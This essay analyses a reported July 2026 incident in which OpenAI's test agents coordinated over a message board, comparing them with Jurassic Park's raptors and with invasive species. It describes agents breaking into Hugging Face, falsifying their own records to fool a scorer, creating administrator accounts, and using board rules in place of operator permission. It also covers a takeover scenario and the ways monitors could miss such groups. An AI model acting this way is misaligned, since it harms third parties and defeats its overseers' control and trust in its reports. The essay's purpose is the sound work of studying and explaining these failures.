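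There are better reasons for doubt. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a copy of the model elsewhere might not have helped. The model's files would also have been very large. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each would fill a terabyte, over a thousand times the size of a 731-megabyte private file the agents downloaded during the attack. Someone might have noticed a transfer of that size, although OpenAI had already missed a lot.

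OpenAI's records might settle the matter, but agents had administrator access to some of the systems involved. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the message board, for example, but can't rule it out because OpenAI made the copy METR studied on 20 July, after the break-ins.

### How the runs ended

An escaped animal lives until something kills it, but an agent stops when the computers running it stop. Many of the July agents stopped together in this way early on 12 July. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some didn't realise what had happened. METR describes one that guessed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

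METR's account doesn't describe any agent trying to keep its run from ending. Some even risked ending their own runs early to test an idea that might help the others, which is very unlike an animal struggling to survive. Their behavior is weak evidence about what they would do if someone tried to shut them down, because METR wasn't investigating how they would behave in other circumstances.

The message board outlasted most of the agents that wrote on it. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted earlier agents' method of signing messages. So the group's habits could survive after its members' runs ended, but only because OpenAI kept launching new agents that could read the board.

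OpenAI began dismantling all this on 20 July. It says its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI had apparently miscounted what it had made, as InGen did with its dinosaurs, though nothing suggests that this version had done any harm.

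OpenAI could stop the model without destroying it. The company says it encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it, so OpenAI could presumably run it again.

### The comparison with invasive species

Perrigo's comparison concerns what a model might do if it did escape. Ecologists consider a species introduced to a new place to be established only once it reproduces well enough to persist there without new arrivals. Many introduced species die out.

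The same distinction applies to copies of a model. Suppose each copy starts *R* others, on average, before someone shuts it down. After *n* generations, *N* copies become *N* × *R*^*n*. Over twenty generations, 1,200 copies would shrink to about 146 if *R* is 0.9, but grow to about 8,070 if it is 1.1. A small improvement in finding and stopping copies could therefore determine whether they spread or disappear. As far as the public record shows, *R* was zero for the July agents, since OpenAI launched them all.

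A population also needs food, and the dinosaurs' diet is a better parallel for AI than the park's fences. InGen made its dinosaurs depend on the park for lysine, but the animals on the mainland seem to get it from beans, soya and chickens. A large AI model similarly depends on the chips in a data centre. If it left, it would need other chips, and somebody would have to pay for the electricity.

Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks the most powerful models can't copy themselves this way for now. He says that copying a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network" (a worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next), and that a model like Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources. But Scientific American reports that researchers have built a prototype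 worm powered by easily accessible AI models, and that they describe such threats as "self-sustaining".

These claims are compatible, because a small model needs much less computing power than a large one but is usually less capable. One copy of a model also needs fewer resources than many copies. A single server with eight high-end chips has enough memory for a trillion one-byte weights, but running 1,200 busy agents would probably take many such servers, and their owners would be more likely to notice.

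A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* warns of a worse danger, AI systems that evolve. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* explains that any imperfect attempt to control how such systems reproduce would favour the ones that are good at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This would happen only if the copies differed from one another and passed on their differences. Exact copies of a file don't differ, so something would have to keep changing the model or its instructions. The study is about future systems, and the July agents were not reproducing.

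Ecologists have learned to act early against invasive species. Established invaders are extremely hard to eradicate, according to National Geographic's *Invasive species, explained*. Its examples of success include poisoning the rats on Alaska's Hawadax Island and a campaign in Washington State against a beetle that turned up in a shipment of bonsai trees. In both cases people knew where to look, but they might not know where to find copies of an AI model, which could be in any data centre with suitable chips.

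The comparison is useful for thinking about a future escape, but it doesn't describe what happened in July 2026. Nobody has shown that a copy of the model ever ran outside OpenAI, let alone that it could have kept itself running there.

### How close did it come?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks agents could cause a lasting loss of control without leaving their developer. In a personal post that Platformer quotes, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with agents taking over the AI company itself. Her starting point was the cheating known from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days and experimented with falsifying their own records.

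She argues that another jump of this size could motivate agents to keep a hidden group running inside the company. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to agents, the group could gain control of how the company develops AI.

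Her figure does not mean a 50% chance of takeover, and her six months referred to agents becoming able to run a hidden group, not to a takeover. The figure also has no clear unit. If a takeover required ten things and the agents had shown six of them, the other four might be easy or much harder than the first six.

The strongest reply to Cotra is that the July agents lacked the aim her scenario requires. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but METR's evidence supports this. In the cases it saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agents aiming only to pass a test have no obvious reason to hide inside a company for months afterwards, and becoming better at hacking wouldn't give them one.

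They may also have lacked some of the necessary abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out in February, before the incident, and the agents have since shown that they can get into real-world systems. But they made little effort to hide from people, and there is no sign that they resisted shutdown.

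Cotra has a good answer about aims. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face either, but they did so because it seemed useful for their test. According to Axios, OpenAI says the break-ins at its own systems also stemmed from attempts to complete evaluations. If a narrow goal can lead agents to take over a research cluster, it might also lead them to keep control of one. The reply to Cotra is a good reason to doubt that July was halfway to a takeover, but a weaker reason to dismiss her forecast about later models.

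### Harm without leaving

In July the agents stayed in their pens, in the sense that every agent known to have taken part was running on OpenAI's computers. That did little to protect Hugging Face, whose private data they read from there, or OpenAI, which had to rebuild a cluster. A sound fence protects people from a raptor because the raptor has to reach them, but an agent can do harm through any connection that its work requires.

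Axios reports that Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the sandboxes where companies test agents. She expects more capable agents with the same motives to keep finding holes, so she also wants companies to train models that are not motivated to cheat. Better sandboxes would still help, since OpenAI's had weaknesses that the company could have fixed.

Because the agents never left, OpenAI could stop them without hunting them down. But it had to detect the problem first, and eight days passed between the start of the attack and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. According to OpenAI, that alert was about unusual activity involving accounts on the shared service. Monitoring only for stolen weights might have missed the attack.

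The hidden group that Cotra describes would not need to leave either. A dinosaur has to get off the island to be free of InGen, but a model that left OpenAI would lose a supply of chips that it could hardly replace.

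## How does a hierarchy of agents differ from a pack of raptors?

Crichton's velociraptors are organised, which is probably why people think of them when they talk about groups of AI agents. In the novel, the visitors stop at the raptor pen and notice one animal watching them from the ferns. Two raptors then charge from left and right, hit the electric fence and fall back. A third raptor leaps at the visitors only after they step forward for a better look.

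The film also gives the pack a leader. Muldoon says that the big female who took over the group "had them all attacking the fences". Earlier, at his dig, Grant tells a sceptical boy that one raptor will hold your attention from the front while two others you never saw attack from the sides, and Muldoon later dies in much this way.

Defenders of the analogy can therefore say that it already allows for leadership and teamwork, but "leader" can mean two things. A dominant animal gets its way, for instance by eating first or driving off rivals, while a manager decides what others will work on. Nearly everything in the film about the big female concerns dominance. The fence attacks are the exception, but Muldoon doesn't explain how she arranged them, and the other raptors may have just followed her.

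A wild wolf pack is usually a family led by the parents, as the American biologist David Mech explained in a 1999 paper. The popular idea of an "alpha" wolf that fights its way to the top came from observing captive wolves, which were strangers put together in one enclosure. The raptors in Jurassic Park fit both descriptions. The penned ones in the film grew up without parents and fought for control, while the wild-born ones in the novel live in a nest where adults tend the young. Neither kind of leader has to describe a job to another animal or ask for a report on it.

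### The agent that handed out work

At least one of OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026. At about 09:00 on 9 July, roughly ten hours after the main message board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file of its own findings and unfinished projects.

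The newcomer, here called the successor, soon reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and decided to delegate. By 13:00 it had made 31 assignments, or about one every eight minutes, and it went on to make hundreds.

METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because METR had to compare two different ways of deciding which messages counted as assignments. But if the successor's hundreds of assignments made up a tenth of the total, the agents must have sent one another thousands.

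The agents the successor chose often passed parts of their work to others, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received an assignment traceable to the successor.

Some agents worked as recruiters. The successor would pick an agent with plenty of budget left to look for others that had almost none and persuade them to try experiments that might make them fail their own tasks.

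One such project aimed to get information about the scorer back to the board after an agent had submitted its answer. Several agents tried this on the morning of 9 July, a few with some success, but then interest faded. The successor revived the idea and put a series of agents in charge of it, telling them to recruit volunteers. None of the attempts on 10 July seems to have worked. Early the next day, a recruit with technical help from about half a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

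Delegation here had three levels, from the successor to a recruiter to a volunteer. Unlike any raptor, the successor kept the project going after others had lost interest, though it hadn't invented the method.

The successor's management didn't always help. The agents' sandboxes sometimes reset without warning, and the successor assigned one agent to find out why, but that agent made little progress. A different agent later built a working system to monitor the resets, and METR doesn't mention anyone assigning it that task.

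### Pack and hierarchy compared

| | Raptors in the film | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The big female dominates by force | Coordinators ask, and other agents usually agree |
| Division of labour | Raptors take different positions in one attack | Agents take on different projects, some lasting for days |
| Succession | A newcomer takes over and kills most of the others | The founder gives its notes to an agent with more budget |
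| Loss of the leader | The film doesn't show it | Other agents start coordinating |

The successor had no obvious way to punish an agent that ignored it. Its early assignments used phrases like "please take" and "suggest you take". Many agents didn't wait for an assignment. When one found the board, it reasoned, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane". Recruiters could be pushy, but they had to rely on argument.

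It isn't certain why so many agents did what others asked. Those with impossible tasks were all looking for a way to fool the scorer, so an assignment often helped the agent that accepted it. METR also suggests that agents may have taken messages on the board for instructions, possibly because of their collaboration training. If so, the successor had authority partly because its messages looked like the kind OpenAI had trained agents to act on.

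A group can divide labour without a manager. In the early 1990s, the biologist Philip Stander described lionesses in Namibia that tended to take the same positions in each hunt, some circling the prey while others lay in wait. Crichton's raptors could coordinate their attack in this way because each could see the prey and the rest of the pack. An agent working on the scorer could not see what hundreds of others had already tried, so it was more useful to have a manager keep track and share out the work.

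The agents' roles also had little to do with natural differences between them, since nearly all the attackers ran on the same model and most could presumably have done one another's jobs. Roles often depended on how much budget an agent had left. Agents with a lot could manage long projects or recruit, while agents with little made better volunteers because they had less to lose. Unlike a raptor's strength, which stays the same from one day to the next, an agent's position could change as it used up its budget.

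The founder gave up its position voluntarily, which the big female would never have done, and carried on as an ordinary member of the group. Later on 9 July it was testing another agent's technique for falsifying records. It doesn't seem to have known that it was the founder. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when they were actually answering its own request for help.

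A peaceful handover was possible partly because the founder could easily write down what it knew. A raptor that has learned where a fence is weak can't leave notes for a younger one. The founder's notes let its successor skip work others had already done, including an inspection of some source code.

### What happens when the leader goes?

When a group of animals loses its leader, the effect depends on what the leader was doing. In a 2006 study of captive pigtailed macaques, Jessica Flack and her colleagues temporarily removed a few high-ranking males that normally broke up fights. No other monkeys took over that role, and those that remained fought more and had fewer partners for play and grooming.

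The July agents went through something similar by accident when they lost the attack's eleven main coordinators in the mass stoppage of 12 July. Activity on the board fell sharply, but by 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator. It helped organise the renewed push that won administrator control of OpenAI's software service that day.

This evidence is only suggestive. The event removed many ordinary agents as well as the coordinators, so the drop in activity doesn't show how much the coordinators had mattered. The recovery also doesn't prove that the group could have replaced them indefinitely, because the new coordinator could draw on a board full of earlier work.

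The successor's share of assignments fell from about 20% to about 5% in two days, yet traffic on the board peaked on 11 July. OpenAI had launched more agents in the meantime, which would have raised traffic anyway, but the group clearly didn't depend on the successor to stay busy.

An operator who wants to stop such a group therefore can't count on finding a single leader like the big female raptor. Stopping a coordinator might slow the others down, but any agent with enough budget and access to the board could try to take its place. Closing the board would probably do more to stop the group, unless the agents found another one.

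### Was it a "sprawling hierarchy"?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* says that the agents organised themselves into "a sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. This boss, the successor, did take over the founder's work and delegate on a large scale, but most of the group did not answer to it, so "boss" overstates its control.

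In a strict hierarchy with one head, all work traces back to the head. In METR's sample, only 9 of the 30 agents had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is wide, from about 17% to 48%, or about 200 to 575 agents on a board with 1,200 users. Even the higher figure is less than half of them. About 90% of assignments came from agents other than the successor, though some of these agents were passing on its work.

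The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious thing the group did in the period METR studied, and the successor didn't start it or lead it. The search for credentials seems to have begun with a suggestion from the founder. After one agent found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face, another abandoned its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Two more became important coordinators that afternoon and assigned parts of the work to others. One of them had been the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it seems to have gained influence through that success rather than by being appointed.

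The successor joined later for its own reason, which was to swap the programs the agents were supposed to hack for easier ones. It assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to those programs, which would have helped it make the swap. They found no connection, and the successor appeared to stop pursuing the idea.

Little of the talk on the board was about who should do what. METR sorted messages by how they began and classed about 3,800 as coordination, which covers assignments, plans and requests to wait. That was about one in eighteen of the messages it could sort, excluding files. More than half shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. The sorting probably missed some assignments, because agents could also give them in replies. At least one of the successor's assignments during the attack was labeled a reply.

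The evidence about the group's structure is weaker than it looks from these numbers. METR searched the transcripts for team structures, but the investigators had little time to read the results. They also warn that the AI model they used for the analysis may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. But the unread results might show more hierarchy than the published report describes.

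For now, the agents are probably best described as a large group that mostly shared information as equals, with several chains of delegation. Some agents with the same task also formed small teams. "Sprawling" seems fair, but there were several hierarchies, and they formed and dissolved within days.

### Hierarchies that developers build

Developers often arrange agents in hierarchies on purpose, though Axios lists the agents' organisation first among its "craziest discoveries". One reason is that a hierarchy needs fewer connections. If each of *n* agents may need to consult every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, which is 190 for twenty agents and 19,900 for two hundred. If one agent divides the job and the others report to it, two hundred agents need only 199 connections. This arrangement is usually called orchestrator and workers.

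Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, learned this by trying the alternative. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company's own account, written by Lin, describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. The project that drew the most attention was a web browser.

Cursor's agents began with equal status and had trouble sharing files. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, a newsletter essay, describes two methods that failed. Locking, in which an agent reserves a file and the others wait, made the agents timid. Optimistic concurrency lets agents edit freely but rejects a change if someone else has altered the file in the meantime. With this method, the agents avoided risks.

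Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). ZenML, a company that sells tools for running AI systems, adds that the workers didn't coordinate with one another or think about the wider project. Each cycle also started afresh, to stop agents from drifting off course. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor wanted to know whether agents could work for days without losing sight of the task, and that the answer was "mostly yes".

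Cursor's hierarchy is much stricter than the one in July. A Cursor worker takes a task and finishes it, while an agent on the message board could question an assignment, pass it on or start a rival project. The stricter hierarchy doesn't make Cursor's agents more rebellious than OpenAI's, so hierarchy is not a sign of revolt.

Large jobs don't always need a hierarchy, either. The newsletter essay contrasts Cursor's system with an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of its model Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. No agent was in charge. Each new agent decided what to do by reading the work earlier agents had left in the shared code, and automatic tests caught many of the mistakes. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

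Anthropic also sells hierarchy as a feature. In Claude Science, its product for researchers, a primary agent oversees the project and can start specialised subagents to share the work, while a separate reviewer checks citations and calculations, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic calls the agent that users talk to a "generalist coordinating agent", so a customer who saw it assigning jobs would assume it was working properly.

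A larger example is Anthropic's search for unknown enzymes in DNA data. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, puts the number of agents at around 950, but this figure seems to come from a count of sessions, or separate stretches of work by an agent. It may therefore not be comparable with the slightly larger number of agents on OpenAI's message board. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that 949 sessions used a total of 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours. That is about 227,000 tokens per session, whereas a single transcript from July often ran to many millions.

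People gave the agents one brief, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. At the end they filed 19 reports for humans to review. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists provided "only high-level direction". So the search had humans at the top and a check on each task, but Constantin describes no chief agent assigning all the work.

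The agents made their main find while following a tangent. One of them was reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the find has been controversial. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the enzyme system does.

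Whatever its biological importance, the discovery shows why a developer might want agents to choose some of their own tasks. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional searches miss any feature researchers haven't specified in advance. Jurassic Park's computers had the same weakness when they stopped counting at the expected 238 animals. Anthropic left its agents free to notice things nobody had told them to look for, and had reviewers and human readers check what they found.

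In July, no human was directing the work of OpenAI's agents or receiving the results, because the successor's assignments went to agents that reported back to the board. A monitor that looked only for agents giving one another jobs would have had trouble telling this group from an approved one. METR's own investigation relied on approved groups of this kind, in which analysis agents often managed large nested trees of subagents.

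## What does coordination add that the analogy leaves out?

In July 2026, the group of agents was building up a written record that any member could read, regardless of which agent was assigning the work. The dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* have no such record. The raptors hunt together and remember where they have attacked a fence, but most of what a raptor has learned is lost when it dies.

### A record that outlasts its writers

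The message board kept agents' posts after their runs ended. Posts also survived sandbox resets, which could set an agent's memory back to an earlier point during a run. METR found one agent puzzling over messages it had written but could not remember sending. Other agents seem to have begun saving copies of their notes to the board in case the same thing happened to them.

A discovery helped the group little until an agent shared it in a form others could reuse. At least three agents seem to have learned how to falsify the record of their own actions before any method became widely known. One of their runs ended about 22 seconds later, probably because the experiment had crashed it, and the other two agents apparently posted nothing that was easy to reuse. Another agent then posted working code. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had falsified something, and others went on to improve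 the method. METR isn't sure why the earlier discoveries didn't spread, and it may have the order of events wrong because it had to reconstruct the times.

In Crichton's sequel, *The Lost World* (1995), InGen's dinosaurs have been living wild on a second island. The scientist Richard Levine watches a raptor nest and sees badly built mounds, crushed eggs, quarrelling adults and a few thin, scarred young. The raptors live this way because the first of them came out of a laboratory, with no older animals to show them how to behave. They can still hunt as a team, but otherwise it is "every raptor for itself", as the blog Reviews from My Couch puts it. According to the fan encyclopedia Jurassic-Pedia, even the teamwork breaks down into a feeding frenzy once they have killed a man.

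Crichton's explanation doesn't account for the tyrannosaurs, which also came out of a laboratory yet protect and teach their young. The first novel also ends with wild-born raptors whose adults look after the hatchlings. Still, the distinction between what an animal inherits and what it learns from its elders is useful. A newly started agent resembles one of those first raptors because it has what training gave it but no experience of its situation. On the message board it could find the equivalent of elders, including some whose runs had already ended. Animals can teach each other only while both are alive, but an agent could read the notes of the board's founder days after the founder had stopped running.

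### Three discoveries and a thousand agents

To see how much pooling findings can matter, suppose a plan needs three discoveries and each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of making any given one.

If the agents work alone, one of them has to make all three. The chance that a particular agent does so is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of the thousand does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%.

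If 1,000 agents pool their results, each discovery has to be made by only one of them. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of making a given discovery, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The chance that the group makes all three discoveries is the cube of that, about 99.99%.

A group of agents that pool their results needs 158 members for an even chance of success, whereas equally clever agents that don't pool their results would need about 693,000.

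The example depends on two generous assumptions. One is independence, which means that an agent's chance of making a discovery is unrelated to what it or any other agent has already discovered. In practice, some agents are better placed than others. If 100 long-running agents each had a 10% chance of making any given discovery and the other 900 had none, the average would still be 1%, but the chance that at least one agent made all three alone would rise to about 9.5%. The attack on Hugging Face looks a little like this, because the agent that found the exposed credentials was also the first to get private data out of the company's servers. Pooling still helped, since a different agent was the first to run its own commands on those servers.

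The other assumption is perfect sharing. If only one discovery in ten reached the board in a form that others could use, the chance that all three got there would fall to about 25%. Sharing in July was far from perfect. METR could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified, and most of the rest were incomplete or corrupted. By the evening of 9 July, less than a day after the board began, its top-level list of entries had grown to 14 megabytes, which is a lot to search for an answer.

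Mistakes also spread through the board. After two large waves of sandbox resets, one agent concluded that they came at regular intervals, warned others that a third was due and persuaded some of them to hurry their experiments, but the next wave came much later. Agents also duplicated one another's work, which was why the successor had begun handing out assignments.

Developers face the same limits in the groups they design. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, write that Anthropic's research tool lets agents save their results to a common file system, so that the lead agent doesn't have to read and pass on everything. But Anthropic found that groups were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same background or depends heavily on the others. It chose research because agents can do many of the searches separately. The discoveries in the calculation above are also separate.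 If each one depended on the details of the last, a thousand agents would spend much of their time reading about earlier discoveries.

Schneier and Sanders also mention a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of agents race to finish the same task. Five teams typically finished about twice as fast as one and used about twice as much computing. This speedup comes from having several attempts, and it is much smaller than the benefit in the calculation, which comes from combining parts that no single attempt contains all together.

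The calculation shows that pooling can make an enormous difference, but it is unclear how much pooling helped in July. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that METR studied. They did reach some intermediate goals that probably required a group, but METR says it is hard to know without more experiments how difficult these were.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents shared files, tools and stolen access, so they could easily ruin one another's work. Within four days they had developed a small vocabulary to prevent this. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to object to a proposal and STOP to call a halt. They called the agent responsible for a shared item its "owner".

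METR describes a case in which these rules worked well. A team had agreed that only one agent, B, would change a particular file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another agent, D, had a spare copy but wondered whether breaking the one-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. D looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the plan, put the copy in place. B later came back and thanked D.

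Other cases went badly. One agent said it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, then allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD, and concluded that whoever did it must be reckless or malicious. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something. Agents began signing messages cryptographically, which let readers check who had written them, and 19 had published keys by the end of that day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

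Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the agents had a "structured protocol" which helped them "resolve conflicting actions". The article compares the board to "an autonomous parliament". This overstates the board's authority, since a parliament has a fixed membership and some way to enforce its decisions. The board's rules worked when agents chose to follow them.

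The agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent found email credentials in the outside sandbox that the agents had taken over, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wasn't sure this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it.

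The veto is less reassuring given that both agents were using a hacked sandbox at the time. METR thinks the agent that objected probably also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Its name on the board, 38148C, matches that of the agent that had found the stolen credentials, apart from the capital letter. If they were the same agent, it objected to emailing a stranger despite having been willing to break into a company.

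The rules could also make an agent more willing to act without permission. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that there were no HOLDs and that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face. It apparently concluded that it was free to see what the credentials opened, treating rules that had begun as a way to avoid collisions as a substitute for the operator's permission. Similarly, an agent that noticed a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board and didn't look for a human to tell.

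Outright refusals were very rare. Apart from the one agent that wanted nothing to do with the attack, the clearest example of restraint was an agent with a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither because of the ethical risk, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

### Giving up a run for the group

Much of the group's research depended on agents taking risks with their own tasks, in what METR calls "self-risking experiments". On 9 July one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash its run. The volunteer announced the experiment and sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

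Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research who wasn't involved in the investigation, told Gizmodo that he was surprised by "the degree of altruism between these agents" and would not have expected it a year earlier. The agents sometimes used the word themselves. One set up a program to send information to the board after its run had ended, and reasoned that this would be altruistic because it would never see the result.

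But many volunteers thought they had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag expected the scorer to reject whatever it handed in. One such agent had a very large budget left and hesitated to waste it until others told it to go ahead. It then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In fact, the scorer didn't check whether an agent had already seen its flag, so this agent could probably have passed by handing it in.

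Some agents needed persuading. One promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own chances were already spoiled and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent told itself that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness was a reason to do it. It seems to have gone through with the experiment, though METR could not confirm this.

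Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that first suggested setting traps to learn about the scorer built one itself. It deleted the trap minutes before handing in its answer because it estimated that the trap was more likely to spoil its result than to help.

Even so, only a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, and METR noticed none that urged others to do the broadly useful work while working only on its own task. It also found very little explicit trading of favours. A group of this many human strangers with separate deadlines would be unlikely to share so freely. Crichton's wild raptors share even less, since their young have to snatch food from a carcass while the adults snap at them.

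### What copies of one model share

The agents had never exchanged a message, but about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single model. Copies have the same weights, so they have the same general knowledge and respond to a given text in much the same way. They differ in their tasks, their budgets and what they have read so far. A model's word choice is also normally somewhat random, so two copies can respond differently even to the same text.

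The agents probably found it easy to understand one another. In its first message, a string of capitals, the founder named its task and said, in effect, that nothing used the bug's output. A human expert would have needed much more explanation. METR often saw agents understand messages like this immediately, and suggests that they had some shared context because they were the same or similar models doing similar work.

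Copies of a model may also have the same ideas. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same problem with the overcrowded board and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. This time other agents adopted the idea. One obvious possible cause is that both agents ran on the same model. Another is that they shared a problem, since a folder is a fairly obvious solution to clutter.

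The disadvantage is that copies may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them improves the group's judgement less than adding independent agents would. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* agents' estimates is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 1,000 agents, that is about ten if the correlation is just 0.1, and one if the errors are perfectly correlated.

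The same problem can limit pooling. Suppose each of the three discoveries in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being one the model can't make at all. The chance that the group makes all three then drops from 99.99% to about 73%. More copies of the same model won't raise that chance, but a different model might.

The agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts, which dominated the board for days, looks like a shared error of this kind. But the agents had also read the same research paper, the same instructions and one another's messages, so a mixed group of models might have made the same mistake. Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes.

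The choice of model may have affected how agents behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that METR received from a search for users of the main board, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. On those figures, an agent running on Sol was roughly half as likely to join the attack as one running on the internal model. METR doesn't make this comparison, and its 5% is a rounded estimate. The difference may also be due to Sol's agents having less time on the board.

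A model is less reliable at checking its own copies because it can make the same mistakes they do. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the agent said the first review might have overstated the problem, in part because the agent responsible had approval from the board. The board had no authority to approve such a change, so the reviewer had made the same mistake as the agents it was reviewing.

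### What a test of one agent can miss

InGen could have discovered the breeding by counting properly, because a population is the sum of its animals. It is harder to work out what a group of agents will do from its individual members. The pooling example shows this for ability, since a thousand agents can almost certainly complete a plan that each of them, tested alone, would fail 999,999 times in a million.

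A group's willingness to act can also be hard to predict from its members taken separately. In a 1978 paper, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person will riot alone, another needs one rioter to go first, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the next, and soon everybody is rioting. If the person who needs one rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and interviewing their members separately would hardly reveal the difference.

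The agents' behaviour on 11 July somewhat fits this pattern. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the work on Hugging Face before one showed that it could extract private data. The share then rose quickly to over 90%, and newcomers joined in very soon after arriving. Some cited the others as a reason, including one that knew the attack was out of bounds but carried on because its peers were doing it.

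That doesn't prove the agents were following the crowd. In METR's breakdown of motives, getting information about the scorer was far more common than helping peers. By the busiest hour for joining, the board also contained instructions that worked, so joining had become easy as well as popular. To separate the effect of popularity from that of ease, a researcher could give agents the same instructions with no sign that anyone else was using them, and measure how often they followed them.

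An agent's messages can also look unremarkable on their own. METR found most of them hard to interpret until it could connect the agents that wrote them with the agents that read them. Its early transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A random sample of that size would include both sides of an exchange only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), compared with about 90% of the time at 95% coverage. The early transcripts were not a random sample, so these numbers are only a guide. After working with those transcripts on their second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

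Mallen told Gizmodo that people see the incident too much as a demonstration of what AI can do and not enough as a failure to control it. Testing agents together is an obvious step for a developer that wants better control, but a test of ten agents that finds nothing worrying may reveal very little about what a thousand could do. With the figures from the pooling example, ten agents that share everything have less than a 0.1% chance of making all three discoveries. A hundred have about a 25% chance, and several hundred are needed to make success close to certain.

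## Would another comparison serve better, and does the choice matter?

Unlike the raptors in *Jurassic Park*, the July agents had a message board and were assigned jobs, so people have compared them instead to civilisations, office workers, genies and untrustworthy employees. The choice of comparison matters only if it affects what people decide to do. Psychologists have tested this with metaphors for crime, one of which was a wild animal.

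### Crime as a beast

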